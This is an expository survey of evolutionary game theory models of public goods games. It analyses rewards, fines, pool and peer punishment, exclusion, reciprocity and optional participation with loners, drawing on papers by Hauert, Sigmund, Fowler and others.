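Rewards let rare contributors spread, but maintaining full contribution with them takes 0.4 per head in every game. Fines of 0.08 per head are enough to protect full contribution, and the institution spends the money only when somebody defects. *First carrot, then stick* illustrates the difference with an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. If an arts fund needs contributions from only 5 per cent of the population, it can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95 per cent would be wasteful.

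### Rewarding first, then fining

*First carrot, then stick* studies an institution that observes the share of contributors, x, and can divide its budget between rewards and fines in any proportion. The payoff difference is linear in that proportion, so contributors gain the largest advantage at each x when the whole budget goes to whichever instrument is stronger there. The best choice changes from rewards to fines as x rises. If a unit of budget changes payoffs by the same amount either way, the change happens at x = ½ for any s and r.

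Under this policy the payoff difference falls until half the population contributes and then rises. Its lowest value is −κ + s(2 − 2^(1−N)), so with N = 5 everyone ends up contributing from any starting mix if s exceeds κ/1.94, or about 0.21. With rewards alone or fines alone, s would have to exceed 0.4. The next table compares the outcomes for different budgets.

| Budget per member, s | Rewards only | Fines only | Rewards below 50%, fines above |
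|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0%, or 100% from above 89% | 11%, or 100% from above 89% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0%, or 100% from above 52% | 48%, or 100% from above 52% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0%, or 100% from above 25% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At s = 0.2 the combined policy does not quite bring the population to full contribution. The population settles at 48 per cent contributors, though a small push past 52 per cent would take it the rest of the way. If a unit spent on fines hurts a defector 1.5 times as much as a unit spent on rewards helps a contributor, it is best to switch from rewards to fines earlier, at 38 per cent, and a budget of 0.17 is enough. *First carrot, then stick* also compares each policy's total spending over time and finds that the combined policy costs least, both to establish full contribution and to restore it after a defector appears. According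 to *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties*, fines cost the institution still less when players can stay out of the game.

Hua and Liu let the institution adjust the size of the reward instead. It raises the reward while contributors make up less than a target share u/(1 + u) of the population and lowers it when they make up more, within fixed limits. If some reward within the limits gives contributors and defectors equal payoffs at the target, the population settles at the target and the reward settles at that value. With s = 0.2 and u = 2, two thirds of the population contribute, and each unit of budget has to be worth 1.34 to those who receive it. With a constant reward worth 1 per unit, 48 per cent contribute. If no permitted reward equalises payoffs at the target, the reward stays at one of its limits and the population settles above or below the target. In one of their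 examples, everyone contributes at the lowest permitted reward, 0.5 per member. This exceeds κ, so a constant reward of the same size would have the same effect.

### Fining the whole group

Some institutions can detect that a rule was broken but not who broke it. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) gives the example of a nature reserve in China where all households in a group pay the same fine if staff detect illegal activity on the group's land. In the paper's model, the institution inspects a group with probability p and fines every member f if anyone defected. Contributing spares a player the fine only if all the others contribute, which has probability x^(N−1). The payoff difference is −κ + pf·x^(N−1), so group fines give almost no incentive to contribute until contributors are very common. With p = 0.5 and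 f = 1, contributors spread only if they start above 95 per cent of the population.

The fine may also provoke contributors to punish defectors in their group. If each does so with probability q, at a cost of γ per fine of β, the payoff difference gains the term pq(N − 1)[βx − γ(1 − x)]. With q = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.3, the threshold drops to 51 per cent. Both terms rise with x, so the outcome is still bistable, and full defection remains stable for all parameter values. The threshold is highest at intermediate group sizes, but the field study that prompted the model reported that cooperation was best at those sizes.

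### Paying for punishment in advance

Members of a group can also finance the institution themselves, as settlers do when they hire a sheriff. Sigmund and colleagues call this pool punishment. A pool punisher contributes and also pays a fee G into a punishment fund before the game, and each pool punisher's payment adds β to the fine of every defector in the group. With w as the share of pool punishers, and leaving out the benefit B that everyone receives, the payoffs are

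- cooperators: −κ
- defectors: −(N − 1)βw
- pool punishers: −κ − G

Without cooperators, the payoff difference between pool punishers and defectors is (N − 1)βw − κ − G, where w is the punishers' share of the population. With β = 0.6 and G = 0.2, punishers earn more than defectors once w exceeds 25 per cent. Peer punishers who impose the same fine at a cost of 0.2 each time need a share above 37.5 per cent, because when they are rare each one usually pays to fine four defectors, while a pool punisher pays a single fee.

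Cooperators undermine this arrangement faster than they undermine peer punishment, because they earn G more than pool punishers in every population, including one without defectors. There is therefore no line of rest points on which punishers could persist. Cooperators displace the punishers, defectors displace the cooperators, and the population always ends up defecting.

The fee's one advantage is that everyone can see who has not paid it. If the fund also fines cooperators, their payoff becomes −κ − (N − 1)βw, and punishers earn more than cooperators wherever w exceeds G/[(N − 1)β], which is 8 per cent here. Cooperators then always earn κ less than defectors, so they disappear, and the population ends up as either all pool punishers or all defectors. Neither cooperators nor defectors can invade a population of pool punishers, but its members each earn 1.8 instead of 2, because they must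 pay the fee even when there is nobody to fine.

Second-order fines are less effective in the hands of peer punishers. Sigmund and colleagues assume that a peer punisher notices a cooperator's failure to punish only if the group contains a defector. Without defectors, every mixture of cooperators and punishers is still a rest point, and their simulations hardly change. The payoffs do, however, alter what happens during a small influx of defectors. While y is small, the punishers' payoff minus the cooperators' is about

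(N − 1)y[(N − 2)(βw − γx) − γ].

With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, this is positive if more than a third of the population punishes. Each influx then raises the punishers' share instead of lowering it. Between influxes, the population changes only by chance, but chance can still reduce the punishers' share below the level from which it can recover.

### Sharing the task at random

A group can also divide the burden of punishing among all its contributors. In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), each contributor is chosen to punish with probability p. If a group has at least one punisher, every defector in it is fined β, and the punishers split a cost equal to the sum of the fines. A lone punisher among four defectors therefore loses 4β.

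Let A = 1 − (1 − px)^(N−1) be the probability that a defector's group contains a punisher, so that a defector expects to pay βA. Total costs equal total fines, so the average contributor pays βA(1 − x)/x, and

g(x) = −κ + βA − βA(1 − x)/x = −κ + βA(2x − 1)/x.

The last term is negative while contributors are in the minority, because they spend as much on punishment as they impose in fines, and so pay more per head than the non-contributors. The payoff difference rises with x, so full contribution becomes stable if β[1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)] exceeds κ. The threshold share of contributors is always above one half, and is 67 per cent when β = 1 and p = 0.5.

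The title overstates what this model shows for a well-mixed population. All contributors accept the duty when chosen, so there are no second-order free riders by assumption. If the population also contained contributors who always refused, they would earn more than those who accepted whenever there was someone to punish, and punishment would decline as before.

### Punishing only above a quorum

A peer punisher who acts alone loses a lot of payoff and changes little. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that in the societies anthropologists have studied, people usually gossip first and punish when enough others agree. In their model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 rounds on average. Punishers begin by announcing that they are willing to punish, which lowers their own payoff. If at least t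 others do the same, the punishers contribute and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody. Nonpunishers make no announcement and defect, but they contribute once they have been punished. Doubling the number of punishers halves the total payoff they lose by punishing one defector.

The gain from being a punisher depends on how many of the other group members are punishers. With fewer than t, the player's announcement brings no benefit. With exactly t, the player completes the quorum and secures many rounds of cooperation. With more than t, the group would have cooperated anyway, so announcing and punishing only lower the player's payoff. As the number of other punishers rises, the gain goes from negative to positive and back to negative. This is the same pattern as in a threshold public good, and the possible results are the same. A population without punishers is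 stable, and a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers can be stable too.

When the benefit of a contribution is twice its cost, the mixture exists only if t is at least 3. With t = 5 and the payoffs that Boyd and colleagues describe, the stable mixture has about 41 per cent punishers, and the population reaches it from any starting share of punishers above about 18 per cent. Raising t increases the punishers' share in the mixture but also the share they need at the start. The average payoff is higher in the mixture than in a population without punishers, whereas uncoordinated punishment in experiments often does not raise the average payoff.

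The quorum reduces the payoff disadvantage of rare punishers but does not remove it. In random groups, a rare punisher has no fellow punishers, so its announcement lowers its payoff and brings no benefit. Punishers can spread from rarity only if they meet one another more often than chance allows, for example because relatives live in the same group. With the same payoffs, this requires each of a punisher's co-players to be a punisher with a probability of about 4 per cent if a quorum needs two others, and about 7 per cent if it needs three. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the genetic relatedness measured in hunter-gatherer populations is sufficient. A population with this much assortment is no longer well mixed, so rare punishers still cannot spread under the replicator equation for random groups.

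Their result also depends on punishment changing behaviour. In their model, a punished nonpunisher contributes for the remaining rounds, and the punisher shares the benefits of those contributions. In the earlier models, defectors keep defecting after they are fined, so a punisher gains nothing from fining them.

### Punishing as a volunteer's dilemma

If the quorum is one, so that a single punisher is enough to make a defector cooperate, the population can reach the stable mixture without a minimum initial share of punishers. *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games* (Raihani and Bshary, 2011) treats punishment as a volunteer's dilemma of this kind.

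Take a group in which one member defects and then contributes if at least one of the other N − 1 members punishes. The extra contribution is worth rc/N to each of them, and punishing costs γ. With w as the share of players who punish, a punisher's payoff minus a nonpunisher's is

(rc/N)(1 − w)^(N−2) − γ,

since punishing helps only if none of the other N − 2 would have done it. The difference falls with w. If γ is below rc/N, the two types settle at w = 1 − (γN/(rc))^(1/(N−2)). With γ = 0.2, this is 31 per cent, and the defector gets away with it in 23 per cent of groups. Players who leave the work to others cannot drive the punishers out here, because a group with no punisher costs them more than punishing would.

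### Excluding defectors

Excluding defectors from the shared benefit has an advantage over fining them because it leaves a larger share for each remaining member. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, replace peer punishers with excluders, who contribute and give up γ for each defector they exclude from the group's return. Exclusion does not change the total return, which the remaining members share equally.

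Suppose that exclusion always succeeds and that the population contains only excluders, with share w, and defectors. A defector never gets anything, because every contributor is an excluder. An excluder always earns the full (r − 1)c less its costs, so the payoff difference is

(r − 1)c − (N − 1)γ(1 − w).

The payoff advantage of excluders over defectors rises with the excluders' share w, as it does with fines, but it can be positive even at w = 0. A single excluder spreads in a population of defectors if γ, the cost of excluding one co-player, is below (r − 1)c/(N − 1), which is 0.5 here. With γ = 0.2, it excludes all four co-players and keeps the whole return on its own contribution, earning 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 while the defectors earn nothing. With γ = 0.8, the population is bistable, and excluders spread only if their initial share exceeds 37.5 per cent.

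Exclusion also works differently against second-order free riders. When defectors are present at share y, an excluder's payoff minus a cooperator's is

(N − 1)y[(rc/N)(1 − w)^(N−2) − γ].

The bracket is the volunteer's dilemma again, since expelling a defector saves each contributor the rc/N that the defector would have taken. When γ = 0.2, it is zero at the same 31 per cent. Without defectors, cooperators and excluders earn the same, so every mixture of them is a rest point. A small influx of defectors raises the excluders' share when that share is below 31 per cent and lowers it when it is above. Rare defectors die out as long as excluders make up more than about 4.5 per cent of the population. Repeated influxes therefore hold the population near 31 per cent excluders, well above that threshold, whereas they erode peer punishment.

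These results depend on exclusion reducing an excluder's payoff only when there is a defector to exclude. Sasaki and Uchida note that if monitoring also reduces excluders' payoffs, cooperators always do better than excluders in a population without defectors, and full contribution is no longer stable. If attempts at exclusion often fail, defectors can persist or win. The scheme also requires a good that a group can withhold, such as a fishing ground or a shared meal, so it would not work for clean air.

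### Reciprocators and defectors

In some recent models, rules about whom to help produce stable coexistence. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) uses the others-only game, with b in place of rc for the total benefit of one player's giving. Unconditional cooperators always give to everyone, and defectors never give. Reciprocators who received help in the previous round give to everyone in the group. Reciprocators who received no help in that round give only to players with a good reputation, and players have a good reputation only if they behave exactly as reciprocators do.

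Let w be the share of reciprocators in a population whose other members are defectors. A reciprocator receives help whenever it has at least one reciprocator among its co-players, which has probability u = 1 − (1 − w)^(N−1). In the share u of cases where reciprocators pass help on, defectors benefit as much as reciprocators do, and only the givers pay c. In the remaining cases, reciprocators help one another and shut out the defectors, which yields b − c if another reciprocator is present. The payoff difference is therefore

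−uc + u(1 − u)(b − c) = u[(1 − u)(b − c) − c].

If b is more than twice c, reciprocators earn more than defectors when w is small and less when w is large, and the stable mixture is at w = 1 − (c/(b − c))^(1/(N−1)). Reciprocators lose their advantage when they are common because nearly all of them have just received help, so they help defectors too. This also makes the mixture possible, since reciprocators that never helped defectors would not lose their advantage as their share grew.

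Unconditional cooperators cannot invade, because helping defectors gives them a bad reputation. They therefore receive the same help as defectors but also lose c when they help others. Defectors must be present to keep them out, because reciprocators and unconditional cooperators would be indistinguishable if there were no one to refuse.

The mixture produces little cooperation in larger groups. With b = 3 and c = 1, half the population reciprocates when N = 2, and the average payoff is 0.75 out of a possible 2. With N = 5, the share is 16 per cent and the average payoff 0.24. Reciprocators may also bear a cost d for tracking reputations and past help. Rare reciprocators then can no longer invade, and the mixture disappears if d exceeds (b − 2c)²/[4(b − c)], which is 0.125 here. Sasaki and colleagues argue that below this threshold the cost makes the mixture more robust, because any other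 conditional strategy also bears it and earns a bad reputation, which leaves it worse off than a defector. These results assume that everyone sees the same reputations and that nobody makes a mistake.

### Reciprocators who also punish

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, add fines to the same rules in a game between pairs. A reciprocator who received no help in the previous round and meets a partner with a bad reputation now pays γ to fine the partner β. The reciprocators' payoff minus the defectors' is

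−(b − c + β + γ)w² + (b − 2c + β + 2γ)w − γ.

The payoff difference is −γ when there are no reciprocators (w = 0) and −c when everyone is a reciprocator (w = 1). If the curve rises above zero in between, there is an unstable point and, above it, a stable mixture. With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, these lie at 18 and 70 per cent reciprocators. Without punishment, the only mixture is at 50 per cent, and reciprocators reach it however rare they are at first. Fines therefore raise the final share of reciprocators if they start above 18 per cent, but below that share reciprocators die out.

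Whether they also raise the average payoff depends on β. At the mixture, everyone earns bw² − βw(1 − w), where the first term is the benefit from help and the second is what defectors lose in fines. With the values above, the average rises from 0.75 to 1.13. In the next table, γ stays at 0.5 and the fine varies.

| Fine β | Stable share of reciprocators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 50% | 0.75 |
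| 0.3 | None, everyone defects | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 55% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 1.13 |

A fine below about 0.41 eliminates a mixture that would exist without punishment, because reciprocators lose more by imposing it than they gain from it. Between 0.41 and 0.63, the mixture survives but everyone is worse off than without fines. Above 0.63, the extra cooperation raises payoffs by more than punishment lowers them. When b is at least 2c, the average payoff rises with β as long as the mixture exists.

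Without the rule of passing help on, the payoff difference becomes (b − c + β + γ)w − γ, which increases linearly with w. The dynamics are then bistable, with a threshold of 12.5 per cent in this example. Once the defectors have gone, unconditional cooperators can spread among the reciprocators by drift. If tracking reputations has any cost, unconditional cooperators do strictly better than reciprocators, and the population ends in defection.

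### Protection that needs a quorum

*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game in which the group also faces a shared danger, such as an epidemic that surveillance might contain. Each defector raises the probability of a disaster in which every member loses L. Besides cooperators and defectors, the game has protectors, who contribute to the public good and also pay k towards preventing the disaster. If a group has at least M protectors, its risk falls by a fraction ω for everyone, including defectors.

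A protector's payoff minus a cooperator's is −k + LωΨ, where Ψ is the probability that exactly M − 1 co-players are protectors, weighted by the group's risk of disaster. Protecting can raise a player's payoff only if that player completes the quorum of M in a group at risk. A lone protector among defectors never completes the quorum, because M is at least 2. A more effective technology therefore doesn't help the first protectors, just as a larger fine doesn't help the first peer punisher.

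Li and colleagues use N = 5, M = 2, r = 2.3, c = 1, k = 0.4 and L = 4, with a single defector bringing a 75 per cent risk of disaster. At ω = 0.7, in a population of protectors and defectors, a player gains −0.93, 1.86, −0.89, −0.72 and −0.04 by protecting instead of defecting when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the others protect, respectively. Because the gains change from negative to positive and back to negative, a stable mixture is possible, and it lies at 45 per cent protectors and 55 per cent defectors. Without cooperators, a population reaches this mixture from any start above 12 per cent protectors. The mixture exists if ω is greater than about 0.525, and cooperators cannot invade it at ω = 0.7. Requiring three protectors raises the minimum ω to 0.66, and requiring four raises it to 0.83.

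Universal defection and universal cooperation are also stable for the same parameters. When everyone defects, contributing hardly reduces the danger. When everyone cooperates, a player who defected would save a net 0.54 but create a risk with an average loss of 3. The starting composition determines which of the three outcomes the population reaches. Li and colleagues mapped which starting compositions lead to each outcome by following more than 45,000 of them numerically at ω = 0.9, where the mixture is close to half protectors and half defectors.

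### Slopes and outcomes

The table lists each scheme with the payoff difference that determines its outcome. The slope is the change in this difference as the share of the type named first increases.

| Scheme | Payoff difference | Slope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget for rewards | Contributors minus defectors | Falls | Stable mixture if s < κ < Ns |
| Fixed budget for fines | Contributors minus defectors | Rises | Bistable if s < κ < Ns |
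| Rewards below 50%, fines above | Contributors minus defectors | Falls, then rises | Everyone contributes if s > κ/(2 − 2^(1−N)); for smaller s above κ/N, a mixture and full contribution are both stable |
| Fines on the whole group | Contributors minus defectors | Rises | Bistable if the largest expected fine exceeds κ |
| Pool punishment, cooperators not fined | Pool punishers minus cooperators | Flat, at −G | Everyone defects |
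| Pool punishment, cooperators fined | Pool punishers minus defectors | Rises | All pool punishers or all defectors if (N − 1)β > κ + G |
| Punishing shared at random | Contributors minus defectors | Rises | Bistable, with a threshold above 50% |
| Punishing above a quorum | Punishers minus nonpunishers | Rises above zero, then falls below it | No punishers, or a stable mixture from a high enough start |
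| One punisher is enough | Punishers minus nonpunishers | Falls | Stable mixture if γ < rc/N |
| Exclusion | Excluders minus defectors | Rises | Excluders spread from rarity if γ < (r − 1)c/(N − 1) |
| Exclusion, with few defectors present | Excluders minus cooperators | Falls | Everyone contributes, and influxes of defectors hold the excluders' share steady |
| Reciprocators | Reciprocators minus defectors | Rises above zero, then falls below it | Stable mixture if b > 2c |
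| Reciprocators who punish | Reciprocators minus defectors | Rises above zero, then falls below it | Everyone defects, or a stable mixture from a high enough start |
| Protection above a quorum | Protectors minus defectors | Rises above zero, then falls below it | Stable mixture if ω is high enough, alongside full defection and full cooperation |

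## Voluntary participation and cycles

Every scheme so far has required all N players to take part in the game, but people can often refuse. In the stag hunt that Jean-Jacques Rousseau described in 1755, a hunter could leave the party to catch a hare alone. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) start from this story in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* and add loners, who stay out of the game for a fixed payoff σ. Loners neither help cooperators nor punish defectors, but their presence can keep cooperators in the population.

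### Three types that displace one another

A random sample of N players is invited to play. The loners decline and earn σ each. The S players who accept play the usual game, except that they divide the multiplied contributions among S people instead of N. If only one player accepts, that player also earns σ, because one person cannot play a public goods game. The payoff σ lies between 0 and (r − 1)c, so a loner does better than a player in a group of defectors and worse than one in a group of cooperators. Players cannot change their type after seeing who else has accepted. The examples use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

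Each type can then spread when it is rare among one of the others:

- Defectors spread among cooperators at the rate κ = 0.4, as before.
- Loners spread among defectors at the rate σ = 1, because defectors earn nothing from one another.
- Cooperators spread among loners, but slowly at first. A rare cooperator usually finds no partner and earns σ, so λ is zero and the smaller terms decide. When two cooperators do meet, they earn (r − 1)c = 2 each.

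Without defectors, a cooperator's payoff minus a loner's is [(r − 1)c − σ](1 − z^(N−1)), which is positive unless everyone is a loner. With 1 per cent cooperators, the difference is only 0.04. The three types therefore displace one another in a cycle, like rock, scissors and paper. As in that game, the cycle on the edges of the triangle does not determine the dynamics inside it.

### How loners change the return on contributing

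As before, contributing in a group of S participants has a net cost of c(1 − r/S). The number of participants is random. A participant has S − 1 willing co-players with probability

[(N − 1)! / ((S − 1)! (N − S)!)] · (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S).

The defectors' payoff minus the cooperators' is the average of c(1 − r/S) over all sizes from S = 2 to N. The first part of this average, c, counts whenever the player has company, which has probability 1 − z^(N−1). The second part requires the average of 1/S. The step that averaged the shared reward budget works here too and gives (1 − z^N)/[N(1 − z)], from which one subtracts z^(N−1) for the case S = 1, where no game takes place. The payoff difference is therefore cF(z), where

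F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

When there are no loners, cF(0) = κ, as in the compulsory game. F does not depend on σ or on the ratio of cooperators to defectors, because returns are linear and a contribution returns rc/S to the contributor whatever the others do. The loners' share affects F only by determining how many people take part.

The next table shows how this works for a participant when loners make up 20, 46 or 80 per cent of the population.

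| Participants in the group | Gain from contributing | Probability, 20% loners | Probability, 46% loners | Probability, 80% loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No game | 0.2% | 5% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3% | 21% | 41% |
| 3 | 0 | 15% | 37% | 15% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 41% | 29% | 3% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 41% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Average gain | | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

A player earns more by contributing than by defecting in any group smaller than r, which here means a pair. When most people stay out, most games are played in pairs, and cooperators earn more than defectors on average. When most people take part, groups are large and defectors earn more.

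The value r = 2 is a boundary because the smallest game has two participants. If r is 2 or less, contributing never raises a player's own payoff, so F is positive for every z below 1. If r is between 2 and N, defecting lowers a player's payoff in the smallest groups and raises it in the largest. The values 1 − r/S then change sign exactly once as S grows, so by the sign-change rule for nonlinear returns F is zero at exactly one loner share ẑ between 0 and 1. Hauert and colleagues prove the same result using the curvature of (1 − z)F(z).

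### Why defectors can win every group and still do worse

Within any group, defectors earn c more than cooperators. Cooperators can still earn more on average because they are more often in groups with many contributors, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, illustrate it with two groups of ten players, where r = 5 and c = 1. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group, but across both groups cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

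The example assumes an uneven division of cooperators between the groups. Random sampling produces a milder version of the effect, because a cooperator's group always includes the cooperator's own contribution. In pairs with r = 3, when half the participants cooperate, a cooperator earns 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, or 1.25 on average. A defector earns 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector, or 0.75 on average. The effect exists in groups of every size, and in groups smaller than r it is large enough that cooperators earn more than defectors on average.

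### Endless oscillation above r = 2

The main result of Hauert and colleagues' 2002 paper is that the long-run behavior of the replicator equation depends on whether r exceeds 2. For r up to 2, every population that starts with all three types ends up with almost everyone a loner. For r above 2, there is one rest point with all three types, and every other population with all three types cycles around it forever.

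The population's movement is easier to follow in terms of z and f = x/(x + y), the cooperators' share of the participants. The replicator equation becomes

df/dt = −f(1 − f)cF(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))[σ − (r − 1)cf].

The second line describes the choice between joining and staying out. A participant in a group with at least one other participant earns (r − 1)cf on average, so loners become more common when this average is below σ and less common when it is above.

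If r is at most 2, F is positive and f always falls. Loners may decline at first if most participants cooperate, but once f drops below σ/[(r − 1)c] they increase until nearly everyone has left the game. With r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, for example, participation grows only while more than 62.5 per cent of the participants cooperate. A random disturbance can cause a brief burst of cooperation before the population returns to loners.

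If r is above 2, both rates are zero at z = ẑ and f = σ/[(r − 1)c]. In the example, F(z) factors into (1 − z)(0.4 − 0.2z − 0.8z² − 1.4z³), and the second factor is zero at ẑ = 0.461. Joining yields the same payoff as staying out when half of the participants cooperate. The rest point therefore has about 46 per cent loners, 27 per cent cooperators and 27 per cent defectors.

To show that the population circles this point, Hauert and colleagues look for a quantity that never changes along a path. One such quantity is

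H = σ ln f + [(r − 1)c − σ] ln(1 − f) + G(z),

where the slope of G is cF(z) / [z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]. Multiplying the slopes of H by the two rates of change gives two terms that cancel, so H is constant.

The part of H that depends on f has a single peak at σ/[(r − 1)c]. The part that depends on z rises while F is positive and falls once F is negative, so it peaks at ẑ. H drops without limit towards every side of the square of all values of f and z. It therefore has a single peak, at the rest point, and its contour lines are closed loops around that point. Because H stays constant as the population changes, the population follows one of these loops.

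The size of the loop depends on the starting point. If the population starts with equal shares of the three types, loners vary between 33 and 59 per cent of the population, and cooperators between 41 and 59 per cent of the participants. If it starts with 98 per cent loners and 1 per cent of each other type, loners fall to less than 1 per cent, and cooperators vary between 7 and 93 per cent of the participants. Close to the rest point, one loop takes about 18 units of time, a little longer than cooperators take to fall from 90 to 2 per cent in the compulsory game.

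A disturbance moves the population to a different loop, and nothing brings it back to the old one. Hauert and colleagues call this behaviour "highly degenerate", since closed loops are a borderline case between inward and outward spirals, and small changes to the model can turn them into either. The oscillation has some empirical support, as *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) cites a 2003 experiment that confirmed it.

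### Nobody does better than a loner in the long run

The rate of change of ln z is σ minus the population's average payoff. After one loop, z is back where it started, so the average payoff over the loop must equal σ. The same argument applied to cooperators and defectors shows that each of them also earns σ on average. "Red Queen" in the 2002 paper's title refers to this result, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Players keep switching to whichever strategy currently earns more, but in the long run they average only what they would have earned without the game. The option to leave keeps cooperators from going extinct and raises the average payoff from 0, its long-run value under compulsory play, to σ, which is still less than the (r − 1)c that each player would earn if everyone cooperated.

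The next table shows how the rest point moves when one parameter of the example changes.

| Parameters | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5, r = 3, σ = 1 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 1 |
| r = 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 1 |
| r = 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 1 |
| σ = 1.5 | 46% | 40% | 13% | 1.5 |
| N = 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 1 |

A more productive public good (higher r) attracts more participants, but the additional participants are defectors. Joining and staying out give equal payoffs when the cooperators' share of participants, f, equals σ/[(r − 1)c]. A higher r lowers this value because fewer cooperators are needed to make joining worthwhile. A better outside option (higher σ) raises f. Larger groups reduce participation but do not change f.

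The average of f is σ/[(r − 1)c] over every loop, but the average share of loners depends on the loop. In numerical calculations by Hauert and colleagues, this share is higher for wider loops. They attribute the increase to the population moving slowly near the loners' corner, where most players who want to take part find no partner.

### Why the others-only game has no such rest point

The rest point depends on pairs in which contributing raises the contributor's own payoff. At the rest point, 21 per cent of participants are in such pairs. De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, report that a colleague called this a "sleight of hand", because the model produces cooperation by removing the dilemma. They therefore analyse the others-only version, in which contributors receive nothing from their own contributions.

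In that version, defecting gains a player exactly c in every group, so defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by c(1 − z^(N−1)). This is positive at every mixture, so f always falls and no rest point has all three types, however large r is. Every path leads back to loners, as in the self-returning game with r up to 2. Still, neither loners nor defectors take over for good, because a few cooperators can always start a new burst of cooperation.

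The size of a burst depends on how few defectors it contains at the start. Here too a quantity stays constant along each path, and for c = σ = 1 and r = 3 it is f(1 − f)z/(1 − z). If 2 per cent of a population of loners begin to take part and one in ten of them defects, participation never exceeds about 5 per cent. It peaks at 34 per cent if one in a hundred defects, and at 84 per cent if one in a thousand does. In the self-returning game with the same numbers, participation passes 99 per cent even if half of the newcomers defect.

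### Fowler's claim that punishers take over

In a compulsory game, a few peer punishers cannot invade a population of defectors, and punishment survives only if punishers start above a threshold share. Loners displace defectors, which suggests that punishers could invade a population of loners instead. Fowler (2005) argued in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* that this solves the problem of how punishment began. He concluded that punishers can enter a population of cooperators, defectors and loners and "will always come to dominate" it.

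In his model, participants share the public good across the whole population, and there are no groups of fixed size. A cooperator pays c and a defector pays nothing, and both receive b times the contributors' share of the participants. Punishers contribute, fine defectors at a cost to themselves, and also fine cooperators who do not punish. If p is the fine on a defector and k its cost, in both cases multiplied by the share of the population on the other side, a cooperator is subject to the smaller fine αp at cost αk. The payoffs are

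- cooperators: b(x + w)/(1 − z) − c − αpw
- defectors: b(x + w)/(1 − z) − pw
- loners: σ
- punishers: b(x + w)/(1 − z) − c − ky − αkx

Fowler assumes that b − c exceeds σ and that p exceeds c. A population of punishers then resists invasion by the other three types, and he proves that no other population is evolutionarily stable. Punishers can also invade a population of loners, where the first punisher earns b − c.

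Fowler proves less than he claims. A single stable population need not be reached from every starting point, and his own diagrams show that some starting points lead to punishers while others stay in the cycle. When punishers are rare among cooperators, they earn less than the cooperators do, because a punisher's payoff minus a cooperator's is α(pw − kx) − ky. Without defectors, whatever the value of α, punishers earn more only when they make up more than k/(p + k) of the contributors, which is a third when p = 2 and k = 1.

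Fowler also used the model to limit Boyd and Richerson's earlier result that punishment can sustain any behaviour, even a useless one. If players can leave, punishers persist only if b − c exceeds σ. In the earlier example with r = 0, each punisher earned −4, so any loner with a positive payoff would invade. This part of his argument doesn't depend on the details of his model.

### The reply by Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund

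Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006), in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, replaced the population-wide good with one shared within random groups. They found that the starting composition determines whether the population settles at a mixture of punishers and cooperators, or the punishers die out and the other three types oscillate forever.

De Silva and colleagues restate the payoffs of the group game. Apart from the terms all participants share, cooperators earn cF(z) less than unpunished defectors, defectors lose (N − 1)βw in fines, and punishers earn (N − 1)γy less than cooperators. The ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore falls at the rate (N − 1)γy, as in the compulsory game, so no rest point can include all four types.

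If defectors die out quickly enough, punishers survive. The population then settles into a mix of only punishers and cooperators in which the punishers' share exceeds κ/[(N − 1)β], which is one sixth for β = 0.6. Loners cannot invade any such mix, because contributors earn 2 and loners earn 1.

If the population oscillates instead, rare punishers cannot return. The share of cooperators has no net change over a cycle, and punishers earn the same payoff as cooperators minus the cost of fining defectors. The punishers' average growth rate is therefore −(N − 1)γ times the average share of defectors, regardless of the size of the fine. With γ = 0.2, this rate is about −0.22 near the rest point, so a small share of punishers would halve about every three units of time.

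The table compares the assumptions of the two models and, in its last row, what happens in each without punishers.

| | Fowler | Brandt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who shares the good | All participants in the population | The participants in a random group of N |
| Payoff of the first contributor among loners | b − c | σ, for lack of a partner |
| Whether contributing can pay for itself | Never | In groups smaller than r |
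| Whom punishers fine | Defectors and cooperators | Defectors |
| Without punishers | The population returns to loners | Closed loops if r > 2 |

In Fowler's model, defectors always earn c more than cooperators if nobody punishes, so when cooperation fails, the population returns to all loners. New arrivals can then restart cooperation, and it succeeds once they include enough punishers. In the group model with r above 2, a population without punishers need not return to all loners and can repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

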